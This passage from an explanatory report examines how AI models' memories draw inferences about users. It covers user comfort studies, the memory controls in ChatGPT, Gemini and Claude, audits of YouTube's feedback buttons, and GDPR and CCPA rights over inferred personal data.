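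Participants' comfort also depended on who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI provider used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Even the nine people with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the provider. One said they had accepted the trade-off with the provider in return for help writing emails. Participants had accepted no such trade-off with advertisers, and some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems or trouble managing time.

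People were least willing to share inferences about relationships and most willing to share those about interests. When outside tools were involved, some wanted to approve each action. This fits the earlier distinction between predicting a choice and being entitled to act on it.

Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting users correct or withdraw an inference, keep it but restrict its use, or have it expire. They also suggest showing each new inference with its evidence, so that the user can accept or reject it before the assistant relies on it. Reviewing 411 inferences at ten seconds each would take over an hour. The researchers acknowledge this burden, and a system could reduce it by asking only about inferences it is about to use for something important.

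The study's sample was small, based in the US, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of the 18 participants used language models daily. People willing to upload their chat history may also be less worried about privacy than others. Participants picked half of the 215 inferences and the tool picked the most sensitive of the rest, so the 77% isn't an estimate of how accurate such systems are in general.

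These were also not ChatGPT's own inferences. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, which makes it hard to separate people's views of a company from their views of what it would do with the inference. People might have been just as uncomfortable with OpenAI using an inference for ads. The study is good evidence of the kinds of objections people have, but weak evidence of how common each one is.

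### Controls in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Today's assistants offer some of these controls, though they don't divide them up as the traveller might need. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

| What the user wants | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an entry | Type a correction or highlight text in the summary | Edit the summary or type a request | Edit a topic or ask in a chat |
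| See what shaped a reply | Sources under some replies | A note when some replies use past chats | Links to past chats that Claude searched |
| Keep information but stop its use | "Don't mention this again", for one item | Turn off Memory as a whole | Pause memory as a whole |
| Delete everything | Clear the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps | Turn off Memory and Keep activity, and delete chats | Reset memory and delete chats |

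ChatGPT has the most specific controls. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes two options for individual details in the memory summary, "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says users can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. When Sources appear under a reply, users may be able to mark one as not relevant, which is close to saying "true, but don't use it here".

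"Don't mention this again" is harder to interpret, because an assistant can use a preference without mentioning it. OpenAI says the request reduces future references to the information and leaves the original source in place. If ChatGPT stopped telling the traveller that they like quiet restaurants but still listed quiet ones first, the guess would affect the results just as much and be harder to notice. The help page also describes telling ChatGPT not to use the information at all, which is the safer request for someone who wants it to have no effect.

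To delete something fully from ChatGPT, the user has to remove it from the memory summary and saved memories, delete the chats where it appears (including archived ones), delete any files that contain it and disconnect any app that holds it. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete earlier conversations that used its content. If the user only turns memory off, the chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them when the user turns memory on again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

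*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Gemini's new summary as an overview that users can edit, sorted into categories such as work, relationships and interests, with a history of changes. It is officially available only to adults in the US with a paid plan, but Keverenge could open it on a free account in another country.

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) tested a deletion. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English. After Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer say how many cats Ellis had, but it still remembered that Ellis had changed something about cats.

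A note that someone removed a detail about cats is harmless, but a note that they removed a detail about a pregnancy would reveal much of what they wanted to hide. The test also shows why "forget it" and "don't guess about this" conflict. A system has to keep some record of what it must not infer to avoid inferring it again. If it forgets completely, it loses that protection, so it should also delete the evidence behind the inference.

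Gemini has no dedicated button for deleting all memory. Ellis explains that users who want to remove everything must disable Memory, delete their chats and turn off Keep activity, the setting that saves their conversations. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if users delete their activity.

Claude's topics are the easiest to edit, since each is a short file. Resetting memory permanently deletes all topics, including those for projects. It doesn't delete chats, which Claude can still search if the user leaves that feature on. Someone who wants to remove a detail has to delete both the topic and the chat that contain it.

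Claude also has the closest thing to a "don't guess about this" setting. By default, Anthropic doesn't let it store information about subjects such as health, religion or politics. If users allow this and later change their minds, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it saved. The categories are fixed, so users can't add others, such as their taste in restaurants. The setting also limits only what Claude stores, so the model can still draw a conclusion during a conversation without saving it.

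What a control does can also change. In an older version of its help page, Anthropic warned that turning memory off for an organisation would permanently delete every member's entries. In the current version, the same action keeps the entries, but members can't view or delete them while memory is off. An administrator who remembers the old rule could believe the data is gone.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in their help pages whether a user's correction takes priority over what the system infers later. That may be the most important missing detail, because a user can't tell from the edited text whether the system will keep the correction.

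### Whether people use the controls

Figures on how often people open an assistant's memory settings are hard to find, and the companies' help pages don't give any. The best evidence comes from YouTube, where users have long been able to reject recommendations. It suggests that people often don't know such controls exist, and that the controls may do less than users would expect from their names.

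*Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) tested how YouTube responded to feedback from 22,722 volunteers who had installed Mozilla's browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Volunteers were randomly assigned to groups, and the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback depending on the group, or none in the control group. Mozilla used a model trained on human judgements to check whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. The data covered more than half a billion recommendations.

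| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective YouTube control prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. The dispute is partly about scope, because someone who rejects one war video may mean that video, that channel or war in general, and the button doesn't let them specify which. Removing a video from the watch history worked better than disliking it, which fits the idea that deleting the data behind a recommendation can be more effective than objecting to the recommendation.

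A later audit was more favourable. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. The results may differ from Mozilla's because Mozilla studied real people with mixed interests, while the automated accounts had one strong interest and rejected it repeatedly. YouTube may also have changed its system between the two studies.

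Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adults in the US who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. That button was visible in a service many people use every day, whereas memory controls are usually several steps into the settings. An assistant that waits for users to find and correct its guesses will probably keep many wrong ones. It would do better to mention a guess when it first affects an important answer, because the user then has a reason to care.

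### Legal rights over inferences

Beyond the assistant's own controls, the GDPR gives the users it covers the right to ask for a copy of their personal data (Article 15), have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16) and, in many cases, have data erased (Article 17). They can also restrict the use of their data while its accuracy is in dispute, and object to some uses. Loomba and Leong add that Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and up to date. They say these duties are easier to apply to memory than to a model's weights, because memory usually sits in searchable storage, much like a customer database.

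It is less clear how far the rights extend to inferences. In *YS and Others* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although it contained some. In *Nowak* (2017), the court interpreted the term more broadly. It held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, because the term can include opinions and assessments. A guess that the traveller prefers quiet restaurants looks more like the examiner's comments, since it assesses a particular person and affects how a system treats them.

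Labelling inferences as guesses is good practice, but it could also help a company refuse to correct them. Under guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, an opinion isn't necessarily inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it, but the record should make clear that it is an opinion. If the traveller doesn't prefer quiet restaurants, an entry saying that they do would be inaccurate, but an entry saying that the system inferred this from three bookings could be an accurate record of a wrong guess. The user might then have to rely on the right to object or to have the entry erased. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European law protects people too weakly against inferences and that companies should have to justify the high-risk ones.

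The right to take data to another service comes closest to separating stated from inferred preferences. It covers data a person has provided, which European regulators interpret to include observed activity but not what a company has inferred from it. The traveller therefore has a clearer right to export the messages and bookings than the conclusion about quiet restaurants.

Google's notice similarly lists prompts and instructions as information that users provide, and "chat summaries and personalised insights" as content that Gemini generates. In the EU and the UK, Google relies on users' consent for Memory, so they can withdraw it at any time. They can also ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses, or make changes in the memory summary if they have access to it.

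California's privacy law, the CCPA, is more explicit. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of a consumer's preferences and other traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a company has generated internally, though the company needn't reveal trade secrets such as how its algorithm works. Loomba and Leong's account from November 2026 describes the same treatment of inferences, as well as the consumer's right to correct inaccurate information. The right to delete covers only information a business collected from the consumer, so it may not cover inferences the business made.

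California regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026 include rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. They wouldn't cover a guess about someone's taste in restaurants, but they could cover an inference about someone's finances if a lender used it.

The state's rules on correction are more useful to the traveller. A business that corrects a consumer's information must also take steps to keep it corrected. In the regulations' example, a company that regularly receives updates from a data broker has to make sure those updates don't overwrite the correction. An assistant would make much the same mistake if it reread three old bookings in its own records and restored a guess the traveller had rejected.
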